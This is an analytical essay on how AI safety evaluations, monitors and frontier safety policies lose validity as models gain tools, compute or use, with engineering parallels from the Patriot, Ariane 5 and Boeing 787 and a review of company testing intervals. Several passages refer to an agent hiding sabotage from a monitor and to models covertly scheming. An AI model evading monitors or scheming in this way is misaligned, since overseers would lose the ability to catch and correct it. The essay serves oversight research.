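# Lifetime assumptions in AI safety mechanisms, and what happens when systems outlive them

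## What a lifetime assumption is

AI companies and government institutes run tests, called evaluations, to check advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Companies use the results to decide whether to release a model and which protections to put around it. An evaluation describes one model, set up in one way, at one time, but a decision based on it may stay in effect for months. Many other AI safety measures also work only while certain conditions hold, and often nobody has written those conditions down.

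Suppose a company tests a new model in January to see whether it can carry out a cyberattack without human help. The model fails the tasks, and the company decides to rely on the result for six months. In February, its engineers connect the model to a web browser, a program for running code and a store of notes that persists between sessions. The model's weights, the numbers produced by training, have not changed, but the system can now do things it could not do in January. The company still relies on the January result until July, even though the test covered a system without these additions.

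*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an evaluation's findings can become incomplete when a deployment later gains tools or responsibilities. Such additions can determine whether a model completes a task. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses the word "harness" for the prompts, tools, memory and control software around a model. A harness that saves progress and retries failed steps may let a model finish a long task that it never completes in a simpler one.

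A safety measure is anything people rely on to keep the risk from an AI system acceptable, such as a test, a filter, an instruction, a human check or a rule. A lifetime assumption is a condition on time, capability, configuration, length or volume that must stay true for the measure to keep working. An expiry condition is the event that ends the measure's validity. In the example, the January test is the safety measure, and it assumes that the model keeps the tools it had in January. The company wrote down a date in July, but the expiry condition occurred in February. "Lifetime assumption" is a descriptive label, not an established term. Writers on the subject more often refer to validity periods, re-evaluation triggers, saturated tests or sunset clauses.

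A system outliving a safety measure is different from the measure failing in the ordinary way. Suppose a company uses a monitor, a program that reads what an AI agent does and flags suspicious actions. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools.) If the monitor caught 95 of 100 staged acts of sabotage in testing, it will presumably miss some real ones. Those misses are failures within the monitor's valid range, and the test result already allowed for them. If the company then switches to a stronger agent that hides its actions better, the test result no longer describes the system in use. The system has outlived the monitor, even though the monitor works as it did before and may pass every check on its own workings.

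A measure also doesn't count as outlived if its assumption was already false on the day of the test. That is an error from the start, though it can be hard to distinguish from an expired assumption afterwards. OpenAI cites an experiment in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, raised the budget for attacks on a simulated network from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. Suppose an evaluator had tested with 10 million tokens. The test understated the danger from the start if attackers could already afford 100 million, but it was sound when run and expired later if prices took another four months to fall that far.

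Evaluations usually feed into larger documents. A frontier safety policy is a company's published rules for testing its strongest models and protecting against their risks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies. Nine of the policies contain capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a policy calls for stronger protections. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One common form is the inability argument, that the model is safe because tests show it cannot do the dangerous thing.

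### Five kinds of lifetime assumption

The most familiar kind concerns calendar time. A company trusts an evaluation for six months because it expects little to change before then. The date stands in for changes that are harder to measure, such as new attack techniques or new habits among users. How well it does so depends on the system. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) suggests, as a rough contrast, that evidence about a stable classifier, a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories, may hold for years, while an agent in a shifting market may need to be certified again within weeks.

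Every inability argument rests on assumptions about a model's capabilities. Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals, because that would require both great stealth and adequate awareness of its own situation, and tests indicated that it lacked at least one of them. Outside reviewers replied in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a product more useful, so the developer will be working to increase them. Such an argument therefore expires through the company's ordinary research progress, without any accident or attack.

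A configuration is a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, memory and safeguards. The February change in the opening example was a configuration change. People easily overlook these changes because they tend to track versions of the model. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from AIGI, an AI governance group at Oxford, is mainly about models that keep learning in use. It treats an evaluation of a model with fixed weights as valid until the next version. This overstates how long the evaluation stays valid for a model with tools, because the weights can stay fixed for a year while engineers add a browser in one month and permission to spend money in another.

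Length matters because a model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. Suppose a user starts a session by telling an agent to ask before deleting any file. After some hours, the session no longer fits in the window, so the software replaces the earlier parts with a summary, a technique called compaction. If the summary omits the instruction, the agent continues without it. The safety measure worked only up to a certain session length, and the user probably didn't know about that limit. Developers still have good reason to use compaction. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks with it than without it.

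Volume of use is the least intuitive of the five, because each use may be just as safe as before. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed scheme for authorising AI systems, calculates that a system with no violations in 60 trials could still have a true violation rate as high as 6%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. A system that commits one violation per 1,000 runs would get through 60 trials without a violation about 94% of the time, and would more likely than not get through a pilot of 300 runs. At 10,000 runs a day, the same system would commit about ten violations daily. Higher volume can also exceed what human reviewers can handle. If reviewers can read 200 alerts a day and a monitor flags 1% of sessions, some alerts will go unread once traffic passes 20,000 sessions a day.

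### Stated or latent, open or closed

A lifetime assumption is stated if a document records it, and latent if no document states it and no system checks it. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies may sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, encourages them to state their assumptions. Signatories must explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold". The code lists access to additional tools as one change that can require an updated report. If the February change was material, a signatory would have to finish a new risk assessment before offering the changed model on the market.

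Some lifetime assumptions are only partly stated. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Google DeepMind's framework at 10% for how it handles the frequency of evaluations. The framework mentions a "safety buffer" and allows for more frequent tests if progress makes the buffer inadequate, but it doesn't give the buffer's size or explain how the frequency is set. The safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro has a less obvious gap. Its outside reviewers could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or the model with its tools, long-term memory and guardrails, so a reader cannot tell whether the argument would still hold if the model were given a memory.

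*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should require developers to list and justify each assumption behind their evaluations, and should halt development if developers cannot justify them. That would make many latent assumptions explicit, though only those that somebody thought of.

A measure fails open if the activity continues without the protection after the measure expires. It fails closed if the activity stops, or continues only in a restricted form, until someone renews the protection. If the January test expires in July while the testing team is busy, and the model stays online as before, the test has failed open. If the model instead loses its browser and code tools until the team has tested it again, the test has failed closed, though customers can still ask the model questions.

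Failing open and failing closed both come from older engineering. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists "failing open" as a weakness in which a product responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than others available. MITRE attributes this to a wish to keep things running and hold down support costs, and warns that it gives administrators a false sense of security. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the opposite design in its glossary entry for *fail safe*, in which a system ends its functions in a way that prevents damage to specified resources, including life and property. Srivastava applies the principle to AI with the rule that an expired authorisation counts as no authorisation, though nobody has yet tested the scheme in practice. Organisations are tempted to leave the rule out because failing closed cuts people off from a service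 they may depend on.

The two distinctions are connected. A latent assumption will almost always fail open, because nobody is watching for the event that ends it.

### How long a safety margin lasts

Some lifetimes can be calculated. Developers usually set a test's alert level below the level they consider dangerous, and the gap between the two is the safety margin. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes that the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro relies on such a margin. If a model stays below the alert level, Google DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will stay below the dangerous level.

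Whether that holds depends on the size of the margin and the speed of progress. A rough measure of progress between models is effective compute, training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Let the dangerous level lie at m times the effective compute of the alarm level, and let effective compute grow g times a year. After t years it has grown by a factor of g to the power t, and the margin is gone when that factor equals m. Taking logarithms gives the lifetime in years:

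t = ln(m) / ln(g)

The calculation assumes the worst case, a model that scored just under the alarm level on the day of the test. With a margin of 4 and growth of 10 times a year, the margin lasts 7.2 months, so testing every six months leaves about five weeks to run the next test and act on the result. With growth of 30 times a year, the margin lasts 4.9 months, and the next test comes about five weeks too late.

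| Growth in effective compute per year | A margin of 4 lasts | A margin of 8 lasts | Smallest margin that lasts six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 10.3 months | 15.5 months | 2.2 |
| 10 times | 7.2 months | 10.8 months | 3.2 |
| 16 times | 6.0 months | 9.0 months | 4.0 |
| 30 times | 4.9 months | 7.3 months | 5.5 |

The lifetime grows with the logarithm of the margin, so a company that doubles its margin gets much less than double the lifetime. To double the lifetime, it has to square the margin, for example from 4 to 16.

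These growth rates are illustrative, but 10 and 30 are based on published estimates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives projections that training methods will use that computation two to six times more efficiently each year. Multiplying the two gives combined growth of 10 to 30 times a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also estimates about 10, which it calls conservative.

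The efficiency figure is the least certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives central estimates of about 6 times a year for the most capable models and about 9 for the models with the best algorithms, and the estimates behind the higher figure range from 3 to 40. If computation also grows fivefold each year, a fourfold margin lasts about six months at an efficiency gain of 3 times a year and about three months at 40.

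The formula also assumes smooth growth. Barnett and Thiergart point out that no method exists for predicting the gap between a warning sign and the dangerous ability it signals, or even for showing that a gap exists. They add that the two might appear together, in which case m equals 1 and the lifetime is zero, whatever the testing schedule.

The formula also leaves out anything that happens after training. METR notes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that better prompting, tools and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) can all raise a model's abilities substantially, and OpenAI's own policy treats any single measurement as a lower bound for this reason. These gains use up part of the margin as soon as somebody finds a better prompt or connects a tool. If new tools are worth as much as a doubling of effective compute, connecting them immediately shrinks a margin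 of 4 to 2. Even at the slower growth rate of 10 times a year, the lifetime then falls from 7.2 months to 3.6, well short of the six months between tests.

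## Before AI: machines that ran longer than their safety analysis allowed

How long an AI safety margin lasts depends on a growth rate that nobody knows well. Engineers working on older machines often had an easier problem, because they could have calculated the limit with simple arithmetic. A missile battery in 1991, a rocket in 1996 and an airliner in 2015 each had such a limit, and the people responsible for them learned of it late.

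### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air defence battery guarding the air base there did not engage the Scud. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the General Accounting Office (GAO), the US government's auditor, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

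A Patriot follows a target by predicting where it will appear next. The computer uses the target's speed and the time of the last radar contact to calculate a small area of sky, called the range gate, and ignores everything outside it. The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which the software then converted into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer could hold only 24 bits of it. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* explains that the conversion slightly truncated the clock's values, and that the error grew in proportion to the time on the clock. The GAO's figures imply a loss of just under one ten-millionth of a second per tick, and the clock ticked 36,000 times an hour.

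| Hours of continuous running | Clock error in seconds | Shift of the range gate in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running, the Patriot system's range gate had shifted by 50%, enough for the system to lose track of a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

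The error had been harmless under the conditions the designers assumed. They built the Patriot for Europe, to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour, and they expected crews to run it for only a few hours before moving to avoid detection. In the Gulf, the Army put batteries in fixed positions and left them on, and Scuds flew at about 3,750 miles an hour. The range gate's shift is proportional to both speed and running time, so both changes made it larger. Against the slower targets, with a range gate of the same size, the limit on running time would have been about 50 hours.

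The Army knew of the problem two weeks before the attack. On 11 February it received Israeli data that showed a 20% shift in the range gate after eight hours of running. Officials thought other users did not run their systems that long, but they corrected the software anyway and released the new version on 16 February. They did not use the data to work out when the system would stop tracking altogether. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, without saying how long was too long. A specific time limit would have been enough to prevent the failure, because restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

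This was a latent assumption about running time, and the battery failed open, staying switched on for about 80 hours after it had lost the ability to track a Scud. Its crew had no figure for how long it could run before that happened.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 failed on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, because of a change of configuration. After about 37 seconds, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the accident to software inherited from Ariane 4.

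Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 each carried two inertial reference units, one active and one in reserve, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement. One software routine aligned the sensors before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4, engineers had let it run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode so that, if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, the crew could restart the countdown without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it. The board presumed that engineers kept the feature because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well.

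While it ran, the routine calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and the value became too large to convert. The reserve unit, which ran the same software as the active unit, shut down first. The active unit registered an error and shut down one 72-millisecond cycle later. It then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned so sharply that the air tore off its boosters, which triggered its self-destruct system.

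The engineers had considered this kind of error and found seven variables that could cause it. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80%, reasoning that these three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That reasoning was wrong for horizontal velocity. The source code contained no justification for leaving the variables unprotected, and the board found no evidence that anyone had checked them against flight path data. The project partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 flight path out of the units' specification. Several organisations had agreed to the assumption, but the board concluded that the volume of documentation had unintentionally hidden it from outside reviewers.

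A ground test with simulated signals from the Ariane 5 flight path would have exposed the fault. The project had planned to include the real units in its full flight simulations, but in 1992 decided to use software models instead. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board accepted the technical arguments for this decision, but saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment.

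The board called for a "declaration of limitation" for every device a mission depends on, stating the operating restrictions that follow from its design. Its other proposals, which the European Space Agency lists in *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, include running only the software functions needed in flight and never letting a sensor stop sending its best available data. Ariane's designers had expected errors to come from random hardware faults. These rarely strike two units at once, so it makes sense to shut down the faulty unit and switch to the reserve. Switching doesn't help with a software error if the reserve runs the same software, because the error affects both units.

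### The Boeing 787's 248-day counter

In laboratory testing, Boeing found that each generator control unit on its 787 contained a software counter that would overflow after 248 days of continuous power, putting the unit into failsafe mode. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not publish the counter's size, but a signed 32-bit counter that counts hundredths of a second would overflow after 248 days.

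The FAA warned in a directive in the Federal Register (2015) about the four main units that control an aircraft's engine generators. If an airline powered up all four at the same time and never switched them off, they would all enter failsafe mode after 248 days, whatever the phase of flight. The aircraft would lose all its alternating current, and the pilots could lose control. Failsafe mode protects an aircraft when one unit has a fault and the others keep running, but it is dangerous when all four reach the same time limit at once. Designers of AI systems with a shared expiry date face a similar risk.

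The FAA ordered airlines to switch off the aircraft's electrical power at least every 120 days, and considered the matter urgent enough to skip the usual public consultation. The job took an hour and cost about $85 in labour, and the order affected 28 aircraft registered in the United States. The interval is less than half the limit, so an airline that missed one shutdown would still reach only day 240 before the next. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced this temporary order and gave airlines 12 months to install corrected software. Airlines could stop the regular shutdowns once they had installed it.

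A restart would have removed the danger in both the Patriot and the 787. The FAA required operators to restart the 787 within a set interval, whereas the Army's message only warned against running the Patriot for very long.

### How the nuclear industry lists its time limits

US law limits a nuclear reactor's operating licence to 40 years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule from July 2026, that Congress chose this figure for "antitrust and financial reasons", not for safety. Engineers still based safety calculations on it, so plant owners have to find and check those calculations before they can renew a licence.

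The licence renewal rule, Part 54 of the NRC's regulations, calls them time-limited aging analyses. Under the eCFR's *§ 54.3 Definitions*, part of a continuously updated online version of the federal regulations, a calculation counts as one if it meets six criteria:

1. It involves equipment or structures that fall within the scope of licence renewal.
2. It considers the effects of ageing.
3. It relies on time-limited assumptions that come from the current operating term, such as 40 years.
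4. The plant's owner considered it relevant when making a safety determination.
5. It supports conclusions about whether the equipment can do its job.
6. It belongs to the plant's current licensing basis, the set of requirements and written commitments that bind the plant.

An owner who applies for renewal must list these analyses. For each one, the owner must show that it remains valid for the longer period, extend the calculation to the end of that period, or show that a programme will manage the effects of ageing. The NRC sets out these options in *Reactor License Renewal Safety*.

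Suppose engineers calculated that a pipe can withstand 500 cycles of heating and cooling, and assumed that the plant would stay below this number for 40 years. If the plant has been through 240 cycles by year 40, it is on course for 360 by year 60, and the analysis remains valid. If it has been through 400, it is on course for 600, so the engineers must calculate whether the pipe can withstand that many. If they can't show that it can, the owner can inspect the pipe for cracks and repair it when necessary.

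The NRC concentrates its renewal review on parts that have no moving components and are not routinely replaced, such as reactor vessels, pipes and cables, because these parts generally lack signs of wear that staff can easily monitor. It leaves out items such as switches and batteries. By the same reasoning, AI developers should worry most about measures that give no sign when they stop working, such as an instruction that has dropped out of a long session.

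The sixth criterion is convenient, but it is also a weakness. It limits the list to analyses already in the licensing basis, which the NRC does not require applicants to compile or recheck for renewal. The procedure works well for assumptions that somebody wrote down and then forgot, but it could easily miss unrecorded ones.

Under the current rule, a renewal adds at most 20 years. When the NRC set this limit in 1991, it wanted "a useful opportunity to validate and reassess" what engineers knew about ageing. Its July proposal would allow 40 years, so some plants could apply to run for a total of 100 or 120 years. The NRC argues that most US reactors have already passed 40 years, and that it has found no basic gap in the understanding of ageing that owners could not deal with. It concedes that new kinds of damage may emerge and that known kinds may progress faster than expected. Its guidance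 for reviewers covers only 80 years of operation, so applicants seeking longer would have to consider what the guidance leaves out. They would still have to list their time-limited analyses, but renewals would require them to re-examine those analyses half as often.

NRC chairman Ho Nieh told reporters that the commission hoped to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The change was still a proposal in late October, when the NRC finalised a different rule. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) describes that rule as the first major change to reactor regulations under the same presidential order.

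### The aircraft limit of validity

Aviation regulators turned their attention to ageing aircraft after an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot section of its upper fuselage in flight in April 1988. The Flight Safety Foundation dates the campaign against widespread fatigue damage from this accident. Such damage consists of small cracks in many places that can together weaken a structure, even if each would be harmless alone. The campaign led to a rule that the FAA published in *Aging Airplane Program* (2010).

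The rule requires manufacturers to set a limit of validity for each affected model, which is the number of flights, flight hours or both for which they have demonstrated that widespread fatigue damage will not occur. The regulatory text, reproduced in OMB.report's *Widespread Fatigue Damage*, also requires test evidence. The rule covered 4,198 aircraft on the US register and all future transport designs, according to AviationPros' *FAA Adopts "Comprehensive Solution" to Widespread Fatigue on Aging Aircraft*. An aircraft that reaches its limit may no longer fly, though anyone may apply for an extension, according to AIN's *FAA Issues Final Transport Category Fatigue Rule* (2010).

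The limit applies to the engineering data behind an aircraft's maintenance programme. An aircraft beyond the limit may be sound, but nobody has shown that it is. The rule fails closed, so without that evidence the aircraft must stop flying. The rule also measures age by use, because each flight pressurises the cabin and stretches the fuselage. An aircraft that makes eight short trips a day therefore ages faster than one that makes a single long trip.

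The rule allowed up to 11 years for full compliance. Manufacturers had between 18 months and five years to comply, depending on the aircraft, and operators then had another two and a half to six years.

### Where the comparison with AI holds, and where it breaks

Ariane 5 is the closest parallel. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board wrote that software "does not fail in the same sense as a mechanical system". The alignment routine had worked on Ariane 4 and became dangerous because engineers put it into a faster rocket. A company makes the same kind of assumption when it reuses last year's monitor on a stronger model because the monitor worked well before. The board's declaration of limitation would suit AI with little change. An evaluator could state which model, tools, computing budget and session length a test covered, and anyone who later changed one of these would know that the result might no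 longer apply.

AI developers could count use as well as time, as the aircraft industry does. A limit of 100,000 agent runs, or one that expires when the agent gets a new tool, follows the risk more closely than a date six months away.

AI capabilities are harder to predict than the ageing of an aircraft. Engineers have studied metal fatigue for more than a century, and a manufacturer can pressurise a test fuselage thousands of times in a few months to learn what condition a fleet will be in decades later. AI evaluators cannot test next year's model in advance, and the growth rates they would need for a forecast are very uncertain. A model can also gain an important ability as soon as somebody connects it to a new tool, whereas fatigue builds up gradually. Attackers add to the difficulty because, unlike cracks, they adapt to the methods used to detect them and search for whatever a filter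 misses.

The nuclear industry's knowledge is incomplete too, as the NRC concedes, but it has decades of operating experience with reactors that change slowly.

This difference affects how much of the nuclear procedure AI developers can use. They can show that a test remains valid if the model, its tools and the threats against it have stayed the same. They can also manage the risk by watching for signs of change and restricting the system if they see any. Extending an old result by calculation is much harder to justify, because it requires a law of growth, and there is no settled law for how model abilities grow. A company that extends a six-month test result to a year because a trend line looks reassuring is like an aircraft manufacturer that extends a limit of validity without any fatigue data.

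## 2023 to 2024: company policies set testing intervals and margins

In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the first frontier safety policies, in which they said how often they would test their models for dangerous abilities. A test result would remain valid until training had grown by a certain factor or, in two of the three policies, until three months had passed. Unlike the Army with its Patriot batteries, the companies set numerical limits before anything had gone wrong. These numbers depended on how fast the companies expected AI to improve, and after a year Anthropic reported that it could not confidently establish one of its own numbers.

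### The White House commitments of July 2023

Shortly before these policies appeared, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the US government, including a promise to test their systems before release. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited commitments about particular models to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier". *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists the models that defined this frontier: GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2.

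The scope therefore depended on the leading models of July 2023. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that a model that only equalled GPT-4 fell outside it, and narrower systems apparently did too. As the industry improved, more and more new models would surpass the July 2023 leaders, until the scope included quite ordinary ones. This is fairly safe, because the scope covers more models over time. But it doesn't distinguish a model slightly better than GPT-4 from one far beyond it.

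A second group of companies signed in September. For them, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) set the threshold at each company's own most advanced model instead of the industry frontier. Under the July wording, a company well behind GPT-4 could have released several models, each stronger than its last, before the commitments applied to any of them. Neither version had a fixed end date, and both groups intended their commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

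### Anthropic's first policy, number by number

Anthropic (2023) put version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* into effect on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a significant risk of catastrophe. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities were about to exceed what its protections could handle.

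The company thought the ASL-3 requirements might start to matter "in the next year or two". It first treated a model as ASL-3 in May 2025, 20 months later, so the broad forecast was right. The policy's more precise numbers are harder to check.

Anthropic promised to test for ASL-3 abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It proposed to estimate effective compute from general measures of performance, such as how well a model predicts unseen text. The rule relies on dangerous abilities growing in step with these measures. If an ability appeared suddenly while text prediction improved smoothly, a model could go from harmless to dangerous between two tests.

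To avoid overshooting the dangerous level, Anthropic aimed to design tests that would trigger an alarm when a model had one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach it. Suppose a model scores just under the alarm level. The next test is due at four times the model's current effective compute, and the danger begins at six times. If a training run adds effective compute at a steady rate and takes 30 days to reach the fourfold mark, it will reach the sixfold mark 20 days later. Anthropic would have those 20 days to run the test and act on the result while training continued.

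This works only if the buffer really is sixfold. For self-replication, Anthropic planned to use tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours, and listed five examples as placeholders. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks triggered the alarm. Anthropic chose 50% to create the buffer, but the policy gave no calculation or explanation to show that a model at that threshold would be a factor of six away from danger. Five tasks are also very few, as a commenter noted under Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), a critical blog post. A model able to pass 60% of all such tasks would pass fewer than three of five randomly chosen ones, and so not trigger the alarm, about 32% of the time.

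The three-month interval covered improvements that need no new training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools. It rested on the assumption that three months of such work could not use up the buffer. Anthropic later informally estimated that these improvements were equivalent to multiplying effective compute by 3 each year, or by about 1.3 in three months. By that estimate, a model in the worst case would gain almost a factor of 4 from training and another factor of 1.3 from later improvements before its next test. Multiplied together, these come to about 5.3, just inside the sixfold buffer.

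Anthropic also made an allowance for improvements after a test. It would count a model as ASL-3 if the model already had the dangerous abilities or could gain them through further work costing less than 1% of its training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that is $1 million. Anthropic thought that anyone could almost certainly remove a model's safety training for less than this, so a model's refusals did not count as evidence that it lacked the abilities. The allowance covered only the best techniques known at the time. It relied on nobody soon finding a much cheaper one, and on a thief not spending more than 1%. Anthropic acknowledged a small risk that a stolen ASL-3 model could survive and spread after new techniques were discovered, because the improvement they would bring is so hard to estimate.

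Finally, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 and its tests before it continued training any model that had triggered the ASL-3 warning. The company compared its approach to building an aeroplane while flying it. The promise presupposes that people can describe the next level's dangers before seeing a model that poses them, and faster than the company can train one.

*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Anthropic had still not publicly defined ASL-4 when it treated Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had redefined the levels as sets of protections rather than types of model. Anthropic had done part of what the original promise called for, though, by adding a threshold in March 2025 for helping state weapons programmes,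 which would require more than ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic would pause training if a test raised the alarm and the next level's protections were not ready. It would lock down a model's weights and consider deleting them if the model had already passed the next level. The policy was therefore designed to fail closed after an alarm, but it had no such step for an overdue test and would fail open in that case.

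### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* set a shorter testing interval during training and no interval based on calendar time. OpenAI would test as often as needed to catch any "non-trivial capability change", including whenever effective compute more than doubled and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. A team would also report monthly to the company's leadership and board, unless they changed the schedule.

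OpenAI relied on forecasts rather than a specified buffer. It would strengthen its protections if it expected a model to reach a dangerous level. In one of the framework's example scenarios, staff discover a much more effective way of prompting models. They update their forecast and find that a model still in training will reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks within six months. OpenAI halts that model's development until it has protections in place.

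A fixed testing interval could miss a major breakthrough. But somebody has to decide which breakthroughs are major and which changes are trivial, and outsiders cannot check those decisions. OpenAI's approach also assumes that the company can forecast dangerous abilities early enough to prepare for them.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, called its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The company was "aiming" to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It planned to design the tests to give a warning before a model came within one of these intervals of a critical level.

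Google DeepMind's buffer was thus the same size as its testing interval. A model just under the alarm level at one test could reach the dangerous level by the time the next was due, leaving no time to run it. Anthropic had allowed for this by testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute and setting the buffer at sixfold. Compute and fine-tuning can also both advance between the same two tests. By Anthropic's estimate of later improvements, a sixfold increase in effective compute and three months of fine-tuning would together equal a 7.9-fold increase.

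The blog post *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious* objected that these intervals were an aim, not a commitment. Google DeepMind had also not yet put the framework into operation. It planned to do so by early 2025, which it expected to be well before the risks materialised. That expectation was itself an assumption about the speed of AI progress.

The table compares the intervals, including those in Anthropic's 2024 revision. The last column uses that revision's estimates that training computation grew by a factor of 4.2 a year and that better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8, for a combined factor of 11.8 a year.

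| Policy | Test at this growth in effective compute | Calendar interval | Stated buffer | Time for effective compute to grow that much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 3 months | 6 times | 6.7 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | more than 2 times | none for tests | none | 3.4 months |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times (an aim) | 3 months of fine-tuning (an aim) | 6 times or 3 months of fine-tuning | 8.7 months |
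| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times | 6 months | none | 6.7 months |

At this average rate, a company would reach the three-month limit well before the compute limit in both policies that had one. But a company's models improve in jumps, and one large training run can pass a compute limit within weeks.

These intervals all served to keep inability arguments up to date. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which replaced the beta, acknowledges that until then the company had been confident its models were safe to deploy because of their limitations. While the company could rely on those limitations, a late test mattered only if a model had become dangerous in the meantime.

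Under Google DeepMind's later alert-threshold rule, a result below the threshold also covered the model's successors until the next regular test, even though a successor may have had a new training run or a new training method. The margin was undisclosed, so outsiders could not check whether it was large enough to cover the growth in capability between tests.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* calls for a justification of how long the company's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro remains valid. It also recommends that the case explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. Someone could then withdraw the case as soon as a successor showed that behaviour, without waiting for the next scheduled test.

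### Anthropic reviews its first year

In October 2024, Anthropic revised its policy and published a review of how well it had followed the original. Anthropic (2026), on a page that logs changes to the policy, lists four shortfalls:

- The company finished its most recent tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks for autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguity in the text could be read as requiring.
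- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers.
- In one area of risk, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that none of these had posed more than a minimal risk. This is easy to believe for the late tests, because effective compute grows by only about 3% in three days, even at Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold growth a year, which includes later improvements. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic explained that it had used the extra days to improve the tests, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

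The missing buffer was a more serious problem. Anthropic reported that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions" and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered this acceptable because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but said it might need quantitative predictions later. Without a reliable figure for the buffer, nobody could show whether three months was short enough or shorter than necessary.

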